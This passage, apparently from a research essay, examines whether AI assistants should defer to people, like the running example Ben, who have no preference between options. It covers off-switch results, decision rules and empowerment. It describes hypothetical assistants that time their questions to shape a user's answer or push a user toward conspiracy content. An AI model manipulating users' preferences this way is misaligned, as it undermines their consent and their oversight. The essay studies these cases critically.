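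The case for deferring also depends heavily on the rule that people keep the status quo. If Ben tosses a coin instead, deferring scores (5, −4). No other move dominates deferring in the simple sense, but Benavoli and colleagues also consider a stricter test, which accepts a move only if it scores highest on at least one standard. Acting scores highest on Ben's first standard and doing nothing scores highest on his second, so deferring to a coin toss fails this test. Deferring to a Ben who keeps the status quo passes because it ties with doing nothing for the highest score on the second standard.

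The rule makes the result depend on which kind of memory Ben starts with. If he had been born with perfect memory and the assistant offered him an ordinary one, he would keep perfect memory, even with the same standards. The rule also makes a refusal ambiguous, since someone who values perfect memory at −8 refuses it too.

Even with this rule, Proposition 5 can fail when the assistant is uncertain. Suppose the new option scores either (10, −1) or (−1, 10), with equal probability, and the status quo scores (0, 0). In both cases the new option is worse on one standard, so the human keeps the status quo and deferring scores (0, 0). But acting scores (4.5, 4.5) on average, which is better on both standards.

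The bell-shaped beliefs used in the paper lead to the same problem. If the new option's scores on two standards are independent, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, acting has an expected score of 1 on each standard, while deferring has an expected score of about 0.91 on each.

The proof wrongly applies the reasoning from Proposition 1 to each standard separately. For Ben, that would mean gaining 10 on the first standard by accepting perfect memory while losing nothing on the second by refusing it, but he can't both accept and refuse it.

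We can repair the result by comparing the moves for each possible user before averaging. If a user allows the new option, deferring has the same result as acting. If she stops it, the new option wasn't better for her. So there is no possible user for whom acting dominates deferring. This seems closer to what people want from an assistant that defers. But in the first example, the assistant would have to pass up a gamble that looks very good on both standards, because it knows the user would decline once she saw which case she was in.

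### When answers are unreliable

Deferring can fail even for people who have preferences. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of Rob, an AI assistant considering booking an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer always matches her preference.

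Asking gains only half a point, so a small chance of error can cancel it. If Alice's answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. When ε is above about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking.

Ana's assistant can tolerate many more mistakes because it starts out much less sure of what she wants. With the same kind of error, deferring to her is worth 5 − 9ε, which is better than acting until ε reaches about 44%. Ben's coin toss has the same effect as an error rate of 50%, just past that point. But Ben has no correct answer to give, so his answers aren't errors, and a clearer question or a better microphone couldn't make them more accurate, as it might with Alice's.

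Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. With an error rate of 2%, Rob would lose nothing by hearing Alice's answer if it were free to ignore her, and it would book the hotel whatever she said. An averaging assistant could likewise ask Ben for his view and then give him perfect memory regardless of his answer.

Some assistants might prefer not to receive an answer. Neth relies here on a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which implies that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. The theorem assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An assistant that gives extra weight to bad outcomes can sometimes prefer to avoid information because it might be misleading. So can an assistant that uses a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute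 in many realistic problems, so an assistant might reasonably be uncertain whether it will update correctly.

Benavoli and colleagues reply to a list of criticisms that closely matches Neth's. They argue that imprecise human preferences don't require the assistant to have imprecise beliefs. The assistant can hold ordinary probabilities about which set of utility functions a person has, so it still has the usual reasons to value information. This is a good reply, and it depends on the distinction between an unknown preference and a missing one.

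They accept that exact updating is hard, but find in their simulations that approximate updating still does better than ignoring uncertainty. They also correctly point out that their model allows for human error from the start, but this doesn't restore the guarantee. Proposition 1 provides no general guarantee when an uncertain assistant faces an error-prone human, which is much the same as Neth's conclusion. They agree that how an assistant should keep updating its beliefs over time is still an open problem.

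One response to the worry that people might lie is that they gain nothing by misleading an assistant whose only aim is to satisfy their preferences. This holds for Ben, who can't compare the options, only if the assistant lets him say so and doesn't use that answer as a reason to stop consulting him.

### When asking creates the preference

Good's theorem also assumes that getting information doesn't change the decision-maker's goals. Neth notes that a proposal from Rob might change what Alice wants, but sets the problem aside. The problem matters a great deal for Ben, because asking him a question could give him a preference he didn't have.

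In an earlier example, Ben valued perfect memory at +2.8 while looking through family photographs and at −2.6 after a tense phone call with his brother. Suppose the assistant scores itself by how much Ben values the outcome when he decides. If it asks after the phone call, he refuses and it scores 0, but if it asks while he is looking at the photographs, he accepts and it scores 2.8. It therefore waits to ask until he is looking at the photographs. By the usual definition it has deferred to him, because it asked for his permission and followed his answer, but it determined that answer by choosing when to ask.

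Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model in which an AI system's actions can change a person's reward function. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because by then the later ratings outweigh the first.

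Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive to influence someone if every best strategy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. They prove that this incentive appears in a broad class of two-preference cases if the changed preferences bring a high enough average reward and the system plans far enough ahead. Planning less far ahead doesn't always help, because a system that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait when it doesn't account for the resulting loss of trust.

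The paper compares eight possible objectives, one of which judges everything by the person's initial preferences. This would protect Bob, but it can also lock in preferences that someone would have outgrown, or even lead people away from what they would later want. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial preference would make him a poet and keep him one.

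Ben poses a further problem for judging by initial preferences, because he has none about perfect memory. Bob's example seems so clearly wrong because his earlier self would object to what the system did to him. Ben had no earlier ranking that the assistant's question could violate, so a designer who looks only for changes to existing preferences could miss this kind of influence.

The most cautious of the eight objectives allows a strategy only if every preference the person might come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. For Ben, the preference he forms over the photographs favours perfect memory and the one he forms after the phone call opposes it, so the objective allows only leaving his memory alone. Carroll and colleagues find that inaction is also the only allowed strategy in several of their examples, including Bob's. They conclude that all eight objectives either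 risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be very useful.

This doesn't show that assistants should stop asking questions. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe both good and bad influence, so whether a change is legitimate depends on facts the model leaves out. A question that helps Ben notice what he cares about may be the most useful thing an assistant can offer him.

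In later work, Kanwal and Tran cite research finding that making a choice changes people's preferences most often when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. This suggests that asking is most likely to change preferences in the cases where an assistant has most reason to ask, which makes the problem look harder to avoid.

### The right to decide

All these arguments treat Ben's answer as information, but people also defer to one another to get consent. Suppose a patient is torn between two operations and says, "The first one, then." Her choice is as arbitrary as a coin toss, but the surgeon now has her consent. If the surgeon had tossed a coin to choose for her, the odds would have been the same, but the surgeon would have wronged her.

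On this view, the assistant should let Ben decide because it is his memory, even if his answer doesn't report an existing preference. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) draws a similar distinction in its discussion of assistance games: "A mandate is not only an inferred preference." A speech published by the University of Oxford (2026) gives a related reason for keeping people in charge. It says that handing over too much judgement to AI could leave a person with a kind of "autocomplete for life", which it calls a loss of autonomy. A person could lose autonomy in this way even if the AI chose well.

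The argument from authority is strongest when the argument from information fails. Respecting Ana's authority can leave her worse off, because she may choose the option that is worse for her by mistake. Respecting Ben's authority can't leave him worse off in this way, because whichever option he chooses, he doesn't prefer the alternative.

It also lets the assistant obey an answer without having to believe it. If Ben says yes, the assistant can arrange the procedure and still record that he judges it by two standards that disagree. The assistant doesn't have to conclude that perfect memory is worth +10 to him, or pay large fees based on his answer.

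A designer could build this in by adapting Benavoli and colleagues' approach to shutdown instructions. They propose that the assistant compare its options on obedience first, and consider how well each one does the task only when they are equally obedient. They prefer this to giving the assistant a large fixed bonus for obeying a shutdown order, because the benefits of disobeying can add up over many tasks and exceed any such bonus. A similar rule could require Ben's approval before any permanent change to his mind, whatever the assistant's estimate of the benefits.

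Such rules need to be narrow. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot with an absolute rule against killing. It might refuse to fetch coffee by car because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. A robot can follow "don't alter Ben's memory until he agrees" much more easily than "never affect what Ben wants".

The argument from authority has other limits. It doesn't apply to a toddler in a self-driving car, whose consent would not make a dangerous stop acceptable. It also doesn't settle which of Ben's answers has authority if he says yes in the evening and no the next morning. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this problem with a woman who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order some. An assistant could wait and ask Ben again before doing anything permanent, though he might never give a stable answer.

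The greatest difficulty is that influence can undermine consent. If Ben says yes because the assistant chose to ask him while he was looking at family photographs, he has decided in form only. An assistant that defers to Ben's authority must therefore ask at least as carefully as one that asks only to get information. It should also let him decline to answer, since pressing him until he picks an answer at random is a poor way to respect his right to decide.

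### Evidence that would help

Simulations could test whether assistants keep deferring as they learn that a person has no preference. Researchers could create some simulated users with a single value and others with two conflicting standards, then give each assistant increasingly strong evidence that its user has no definite preference. With the numbers used here, an averaging assistant should stop asking when the chance of a definite preference falls below 1/9, while an assistant that scores the standards separately, or that needs permission before making permanent changes, should keep asking. Researchers would also need to vary what the simulated users do when they can't decide, because results for users who keep the status quo may not hold for people who guess.

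A variant of the previous section's experiment could measure how far questions create preferences. Researchers would ask two groups about an unfamiliar choice in different ways and leave a third group to think about it alone. If the first two groups still gave different answers months later, the questions would probably have created some lasting preferences. If all three groups gave similar answers, that would support the view that an assistant can ask without deciding the result, at least for choices of that kind.

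Another experiment could test whether people value deciding even when they have no preference to report. Participants would first say that they could not rank two options. An assistant would then choose for half of them and let the other half choose, with both halves receiving each option equally often. If the people it chose for objected more, even when they were satisfied with what they got, that would be evidence that they wanted to decide for themselves. Whether they had a right to decide is a moral question that no experiment can settle.

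## How an assistant should choose where no preference exists

An assistant that always asks Ben first may still have to choose for him. He might say he can't decide and ask for a recommendation, or an offer might expire while he hesitates. The assistant then needs a rule for choosing among options he doesn't rank.

### Five rules for one decision

Suppose Ben can choose permanent perfect memory (x), keep the memory he has (o), or take a trial (t), in which a clinic gives him perfect memory for a year and then reverses it. The trial scores 3 on his first standard, how much of his life he would remember, and −2 on his second, how well he could get over grief and old quarrels.

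An assistant could compare the three options in at least five ways:

| Rule | x (10, −8) | t (3, −2) | o (0, 0) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest average | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | x |
| Take the best worst score | −8 | −2 | 0 | o |
| Take the smallest maximum regret | 8 | 7 | 10 | t |
| Rule out dominated options | allowed | allowed | allowed | undecided |
| Allow only options that are best on at least one standard | allowed | ruled out | allowed | x or o |

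Regret here means how far an option falls short of the best option on a given standard. The trial falls 7 short of x on the first standard and 2 short of o on the second, so its maximum regret is 7.

Three reasonable rules therefore pick three different options. Oddly, the regret rule's choice between two options can also depend on a third that it would never pick. If the clinic offers no trial, the assistant picks x, because its maximum regret is 8 and that of o is 10. Now suppose the clinic adds a drug that dulls all of Ben's memories and scores (−20, 5). The assistant would never pick the drug, which has a maximum regret of 30. But x now falls 13 short of the drug on the second standard, so the assistant switches to o.

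Benavoli and colleagues describe a minimal requirement of rationality that rules out this kind of switch. Choosing from some of the options first, and then comparing the ones kept with the rest, should give the same result as choosing from all of them at once. Both the dominance rule and the "best on at least one standard" rule meet this requirement.

The "best on at least one standard" rule has a different problem, because it excludes the trial. Someone who gave Ben's first standard a weight of 0.43 would rank the trial first, scoring it at 0.15, ordinary memory at 0 and permanent perfect memory at −0.26. Adding such weighted averages to Ben's set of utilities doesn't change the preferences the set represents, but it does change whether the assistant may pick the trial. A designer therefore has to decide whether averages count. Counting them seems better, since there is no obvious reason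 to forbid a compromise to someone who is torn.

### Why the units are arbitrary for Ben

An ordinary assistance game uses averaging, which always gives an answer except in exact ties. But the answer depends on the units. If we double every score on Ben's second standard, the options become x (10, −16), t (3, −4) and o (0, 0). Their averages are −3, −0.5 and 0, so the assistant switches from x to o. Nothing about Ben has changed, because each standard still ranks the options, and any gambles between them, as before.

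A defender of averaging could reply that the original scores were not arbitrary, because a bonus gives both standards a common measure. On the first standard, Ben would give up a bonus of up to 10 to have perfect memory. On the second, he would need a bonus of at least 8 to accept it.

But we could also measure in holidays, since nothing about Ben makes bonuses a better unit. Suppose a holiday with old friends is worth 1 on his first standard and 0.5 on his second. Perfect memory then scores 10 ÷ 1 = 10 on the first and −8 ÷ 0.5 = −16 on the second, which gives us the doubled scores.

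Ana's assistant has the same difficulty at first. Suppose the trial is worth +3 to her if perfect memory is worth +10, and −2 if perfect memory is worth −8. Doubling the numbers in the second case would switch the assistant's choice from x to o too. But one reliable answer from Ana leaves only one case, and doubling every number in it doesn't change which option ranks first. Ben, however, still has both standards whatever he answers.

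The regret rule also depends on units. It still picks the trial if we double the scores on the second standard, but picks permanent perfect memory if we halve them.

The worst-case rule depends on where each scale starts. If we add 10 to every score on the second standard, the worst scores become 2 for x, 3 for t and 0 for o, and the assistant picks the trial instead of ordinary memory. A natural solution is to score what Ben has now as zero on every standard. The assistant will then change it only for an option that scores above zero on every standard, which amounts to keeping the status quo by default.

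### Keeping what Ben has

Truman Bewley's inertia assumption, applied to uncertain beliefs in an earlier section, is a rule of this kind. Hill (2018) notes that incomplete preferences have been very useful for modelling people who tend to stick to the status quo. Under this rule, Ben keeps what he has unless a change is better by every one of his standards, so he keeps his ordinary memory and doesn't take the trial either.

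The rule permits only changes that are improvements on both standards, so no series of changes can leave Ben worse off on either. This protects him from the money pumps discussed earlier.

One drawback is paralysis. Suppose a device that records a person's conversations scores 5 on one standard and −1 on the other, or (5, −1), and a treatment that softens painful memories scores (−1, 5). If the effects add up, having both scores (4, 4), which is better on both standards than having neither. But an assistant that considers them one at a time will refuse both, because each has a negative score on one standard. It can avoid this by considering the two as a package, although someone has to think of combining them.

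Paralysis can be worse when a decision affects many people. Mandler (2016) points out in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics* that when people's preferences have gaps, many or even all distributions of goods can be undominated. Mandler argues that adding up people's welfare can still single out one distribution, even if policymakers don't supply the comparisons that people can't make themselves.

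For example, suppose two people with the same tastes share ten apples and ten oranges, and each extra fruit of one kind is worth less to them than the last. An equal split then gives the highest total value whatever the exchange rate between apples and oranges, as long as the same rate applies to both people. This doesn't help Ben, whose decision involves only one person.

The other drawback is that the result depends on Ben's starting point, as the previous section noted, and people can disagree about what that is. Suppose Ben gets a year of perfect memory anyway, as a side effect of treatment for a head injury, and his doctors then ask whether to reverse it. He keeps perfect memory for life if the assistant treats his present condition as the status quo, but the doctors reverse it if the assistant uses his condition before the injury instead.

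Ageing raises a similar question. Without treatment, Ben's memory will eventually get worse, and it isn't clear whether the status quo is the memory he has now or the decline he can expect.

The case for inertia is strongest when a change would be permanent but could still be made later. If the clinic is about to close for good, keeping ordinary memory is just as permanent as giving it up, so the case for inertia is weaker.

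### Taking the sugar

Inertia also gives doubtful advice about some gambles. An example is the puzzle from Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) that an earlier section adapted to Ben:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain plan | Ordinary memory | Perfect memory |
| Bonus plan | Perfect memory and a bonus of 0.5 | Ordinary memory and a bonus of 0.5 |

If the plain plan is the default and Ben compares the outcomes one by one, then under inertia he should turn down the bonus, because however the coin lands, he won't prefer the result with the bonus.

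Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that someone like Ben should take the bonus, if preference gaps can be rational at all. They reply to two arguments that declining it is permissible.

According to one argument, if Ben knew how the coin had landed, he would have no preference for the bonus plan, so he may adopt that attitude now. Francis and Gustafsson respond with a simpler case, in which one ticket pays a bonus on heads and another pays the same bonus on tails. Someone who knew how the coin had landed would prefer the ticket that pays, but someone who doesn't know should be indifferent between them. So people can't always adopt the attitudes they would have with full information.

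The other argument is that only final outcomes matter, and the bonus plan can't get Ben an outcome he prefers. Francis and Gustafsson answer that what matters about outcomes is the considerations for and against them, even when these don't add up to an overall ranking. On Ben's first standard, the bonus plan does better by 10.5 on heads and worse by 9.5 on tails. On his second, it does worse by 7.5 on heads and better by 8.5 on tails. The average gain is 0.5 on both standards, because the considerations about memory cancel out and only the bonus remains.

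They give another example in which an employer offers either $160,000 with 35 days of holiday, or a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. A candidate might be unable to rank the first package against either outcome of the toss. But the toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is less of both, so she can reasonably prefer the first package.

The positive argument uses a third plan, the mirror image of the plain plan. This third plan gives Ben perfect memory on heads and ordinary memory on tails, with no bonus. The bonus plan is better than this mirror image however the coin lands. So if Ben is indifferent between the plain plan and its mirror image, he should prefer the bonus plan to the plain plan.

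To show that he should be indifferent, they use someone who can't rank an apple against an orange but thinks both are better than poison in every way. Using a die, we can set out four gambles for her:

| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Gamble 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Gamble 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Gamble 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

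Each gamble differs from the one above it only in that the poison has swapped places with a piece of fruit. These swaps don't involve a gap, and she has no reason to care which numbers bring the poison. She should therefore be indifferent between each gamble and the next, and so between the first and the last. Those two differ only in which numbers bring the apple and which bring the orange. The same reasoning applies to Ben's two kinds of memory, with a third outcome worse than both in place of the poison.

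The argument assumes that preferences are transitive and that people can ignore any outcome that two gambles share. Francis and Gustafsson accept that transitivity may be less compelling for someone with gaps in their preferences. *Hard Choices Made Harder* develops an impossibility result showing that no decision theory for such people can satisfy a handful of plausible constraints at once, so every solution to the puzzle violates at least one of them. Declining the bonus seems the worse choice, since a person who did so regularly would get about the same mix of outcomes and lose every bonus.

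An assistant can therefore sometimes do better on every standard, without choosing between the standards, by comparing the average scores of whole gambles on each standard separately. It can't use this method to decide between x and o.

This reasoning doesn't entitle an assistant to overrule a real person who is better informed than it is. The previous section described an option that looked good on average by both standards, although the user, who knew her own scores, would always decline it. That case resembles Hare's puzzle, in which Ben may disagree with a version of himself who already knows how the coin will land. But that version of Ben is imaginary and can't be consulted, whereas the user knows her own standards and the assistant can ask her.

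### Keeping options open

Some proposals avoid ranking x and o at all. One is to preserve as many options as possible until the assistant knows more.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model this with a delayed specification assistance game. The human reveals her whole reward function at a random time, and the assistant can learn nothing about it before then. An Uber driver without a passenger is in a similar position and should wait within easy reach of many likely customers.

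They prove that the best strategy balances the reward the assistant expects to collect before it learns the true reward function against its ability to pursue whatever that function turns out to be. If the human has the same probability p of revealing it at each step, the assistant can treat each state as worth

(1 − p) × average reward in the state + p × average value achievable from the state

Both averages are over the reward functions that the assistant considers possible.

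Turner and colleagues tested the idea in two small grid worlds. In one, an agent had to reach a goal without getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner. In the other, it had to avoid bumping into a person. An ordinary agent pursued only the goal, while a cautious agent also received a penalty for changing its ability to achieve 20 randomly generated goals. The researchers then scored both agents as if each had learned the true reward function after ten steps.

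Across 1,000 random reward functions, the cautious agent did better 78% of the time in the crate world, but only 49% in the other world. In both worlds, it did far better when the true reward function penalised the side effect, and only slightly worse when the true reward function was the exact opposite. So the approach can protect people whose wishes the designer has badly misjudged, at least in very small worlds.

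Suppose the clinic charges 0.5 to keep its offer of perfect memory open for a year, and Ana has probability p of telling the assistant her true value by then. If she does, the assistant makes the right choice, which is worth 5 on average. If she doesn't, it accepts perfect memory for an expected value of 1. Waiting is therefore worth

5p + 1(1 − p) − 0.5 = 0.5 + 4p

which is better than accepting now, for an expected value of 1, if p is above 1/8.

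If Ben's gap never closes, p is zero, because he has no true value to reveal. Turner and colleagues note that as the expected wait grows without limit, the agent's best option is to maximise average reward. An assistant that understood Ben would therefore go back to averaging his two standards, with the same arbitrary units. If it wrongly expected him to make up his mind, it might renew the offer every year. After 20 years he would have given up 10, which is all that perfect memory was worth even on his first standard, and he would still have his ordinary memory.

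Keeping options open makes sense when Ben might form a preference later. But it always rules out one option, permanent perfect memory, so it isn't neutral between his standards.

### Giving a person more control

Another proposal is for the assistant to increase a person's power to act, without trying to find out what she wants. Researchers call this power *empowerment* and measure it by how much her actions affect what happens later.

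*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to assistants that suggest code. Routine code has little empowerment value because it is easy to predict. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

The researchers create each training example by cutting a finished program at a random point. A language model estimates the probability of the original continuation up to each possible length. The researchers train the assistant to suggest the longest continuation whose overall probability stays above a threshold. This requires no human ratings and no guess about the programmer's goal.

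In simulations where another language model played the programmer, the empowerment assistant raised the programmer's success rate by an average of 192% compared with an assistant trained to continue the code. A study with 18 people compared it with an untrained model that could suggest up to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. Most participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other assistant. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and deleted less of the code they had accepted from it. More people (61%) found its suggestions relevant, but this difference was not statistically significant.

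The study was small, and all the participants were solving assigned programming problems with tests to pass. It is good evidence that people like an assistant that leaves decisions to them, but not that such an assistant helps someone who has no goal.

The method is attractive in Ben's case because his assistant wouldn't need to determine whether he has no preference or hasn't worked out what he wants. The assistant could find a clinic, arrange the appointments and explain the procedure, then stop before the decision.

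But if his gap never closes, stopping there leaves the decision unmade. The measure also doesn't distinguish a considered choice from a guess, and it can credit Ben with more influence when he guesses than when he knows what he wants. Suppose his answer leads to one of two very different futures. If he tosses a mental coin, his answer carries one bit of information about his future, the most a yes or no can carry. If he firmly preferred perfect memory and everyone could predict his answer, it would carry none.

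A further problem is that the options themselves can change a person's power. Perfect memory might help Ben achieve more at work but take away his power to forget. An assistant that maximised his influence over the future would have to compare these effects, and might favour perfect memory because it made him more capable. It would then be using its own standard to make a choice that Ben's standards do not settle.

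### Helping Ben form a view

An assistant could instead help Ben think. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some ways of representing preferences allow a model to "explicitly surface hard choices due to preferential gaps". The assistant could tell Ben that his difficulty comes from two particular standards and show him how each option scores on them.

They also include acts of will among people's possible reasons for acting, which fits Chang's idea that Ben could settle the question by making a commitment. An assistant could mention that possibility without suggesting which commitment to make.

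This approach works if Ben eventually forms a preference. If he doesn't, more discussion may only take up his time and increase the assistant's influence over him, so the assistant needs to know when to stop. It might also help to tell Ben that he has probably not missed anything and that more thinking may not produce an answer. People may find it easier to choose when they understand that neither option has to be a mistake.

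### The norms of an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles instead of trying to match a person's preferences. A system with a narrow job would follow the norms of that job, and a general-purpose assistant would follow the norms for being a good assistant. They also propose that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards.

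An assistant can follow norms of this kind without ranking Ben's options. For example, a good solicitor whose client can't decide whether to sell the family home explains the consequences, doesn't press for an answer, and doesn't sell the house without instructions. Similar norms would require Ben's assistant to describe both kinds of memory fairly and to arrange nothing permanent until he agrees.

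Other norms would suit smaller decisions. If a traveller has no preference between two hotels and has asked her travel agent to book one, the agent should book either one. An agent who waited for her to form a preference would be failing to do the job.

Of the four responses, this one best handles a permanent gap in preferences, because norms can specify who decides and what happens if nobody does. But norms may share inertia's bias toward the status quo. If Ben must agree to a change but doesn't have to agree to keep what he has, he will keep his ordinary memory whenever he can't decide. This outcome is better justified than under Bewley's rule, though, because it depends on who has the right to alter Ben's memory rather than on an arbitrary starting point.

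Novel states also make norms harder to find. Doctors have long experience of asking for consent to surgery, but no profession has settled how to advise people on merging their memories with a stranger's. For a choice like Cora's, the people who write the norms may disagree about what the role requires, or may also lack preferences about it.

### Does every choice hide a weighting?

Spizzirri objects that such methods "defer commensuration; they do not eliminate it." A system can represent several standards without combining them, but eventually it has to act, and it then has three ways to choose among undominated options. It can use an implicit weighting, which compares the standards after all. It can pick arbitrarily, which in Spizzirri's view gives up the claim to be aligned with anyone's values. Or it can ask a person every time, which takes too much human effort and leaves open what her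 answer shows about what ought to happen.

The objection looks strong when we work backwards from a choice, because whatever the assistant picks, some weighting would have produced the same choice. Let w be the weight on Ben's first standard. With the original scores, an assistant that picks x behaves as if w were above 0.46, one that picks the trial behaves as if w were between 0.40 and 0.46, and one that picks o behaves as if w were below 0.40.

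An assistant can make a choice that fits a weighting without using one. Suppose perfect memory comes with a fee. An assistant that gives each standard half the weight values perfect memory at +1, so it will accept when the fee is 0.5 and refuse when it is 2. An assistant that picks between unranked options by tossing a coin will accept half the time at either fee. No hidden weighting would produce that pattern, so the two assistants are different even if they make the same choice once.

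An assistant that picks arbitrarily can still be aligned with Ben. It can reject every option that is worse than another on all of his standards. His preferences don't rank the remaining options, so picking any one of them doesn't go against his preferences. Benavoli and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often choose in two stages like this, first narrowing down the options and then using a secondary criterion, which may involve some randomness.

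This seems to be the best reply to Spizzirri, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Suppose an assistant serves a million people like Ben and always keeps the status quo when they can't decide. Even if its designers chose that rule out of respect for consent, the results will be the same as if it had given these people's second standard most of the weight.

A designer can reduce this problem by making the rule public and letting people choose a different one. For instance, someone might prefer a reversible trial whenever one is available, or ask her assistant to toss a coin. This also fits Spizzirri's wider argument against specifications that people can no longer revise. A person may have no view about which rule to use, but she will face that question less often than the individual choices the rule covers.

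Asking a person about every important choice is also more practical than Spizzirri suggests. An assistant can save its questions for choices that are permanent or have high stakes, and rely on a standing permission for hotels. When it asks, it can treat the person's yes as permission, for the reasons given in the previous section, without having to infer from it what ought to happen.

### What would settle the matter

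Researchers could test for a hidden weighting directly by giving an assistant many choices between unranked options, fitting a single set of weights to half of its decisions, and using those weights to predict the rest. If the predictions were accurate, the assistant would be trading the standards off against each other, whatever its designers had intended. Researchers could also vary the fee on each option to see whether the assistant had a consistent switching point.

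Another study could offer Hare's gamble to people who say they can't rank two options. If most took the bonus, and still did after hearing both sides of the argument, an assistant acting for them would have good reason to compare whole gambles on each standard. If many declined, designers would need to ask people how they want such gambles handled.

Researchers could learn more about gaps in preferences by repeating the empowerment study with people who had no set task. Participants could design a program or a garden for themselves, rate the result, and rate it again months later. An assistant that stopped at the important decisions might leave some of them with nothing finished. Comparing it with one that made suggestions at those points would show how many people wanted the extra help.

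Finally, researchers could ask people which rule they would want for themselves before they face a choice like Ben's, and ask again afterwards. They could present the same decision in different units and with different defaults. Stable answers would give assistants a rule that people had chosen. If the answers changed with the default, designers would have to justify the default in some other way.
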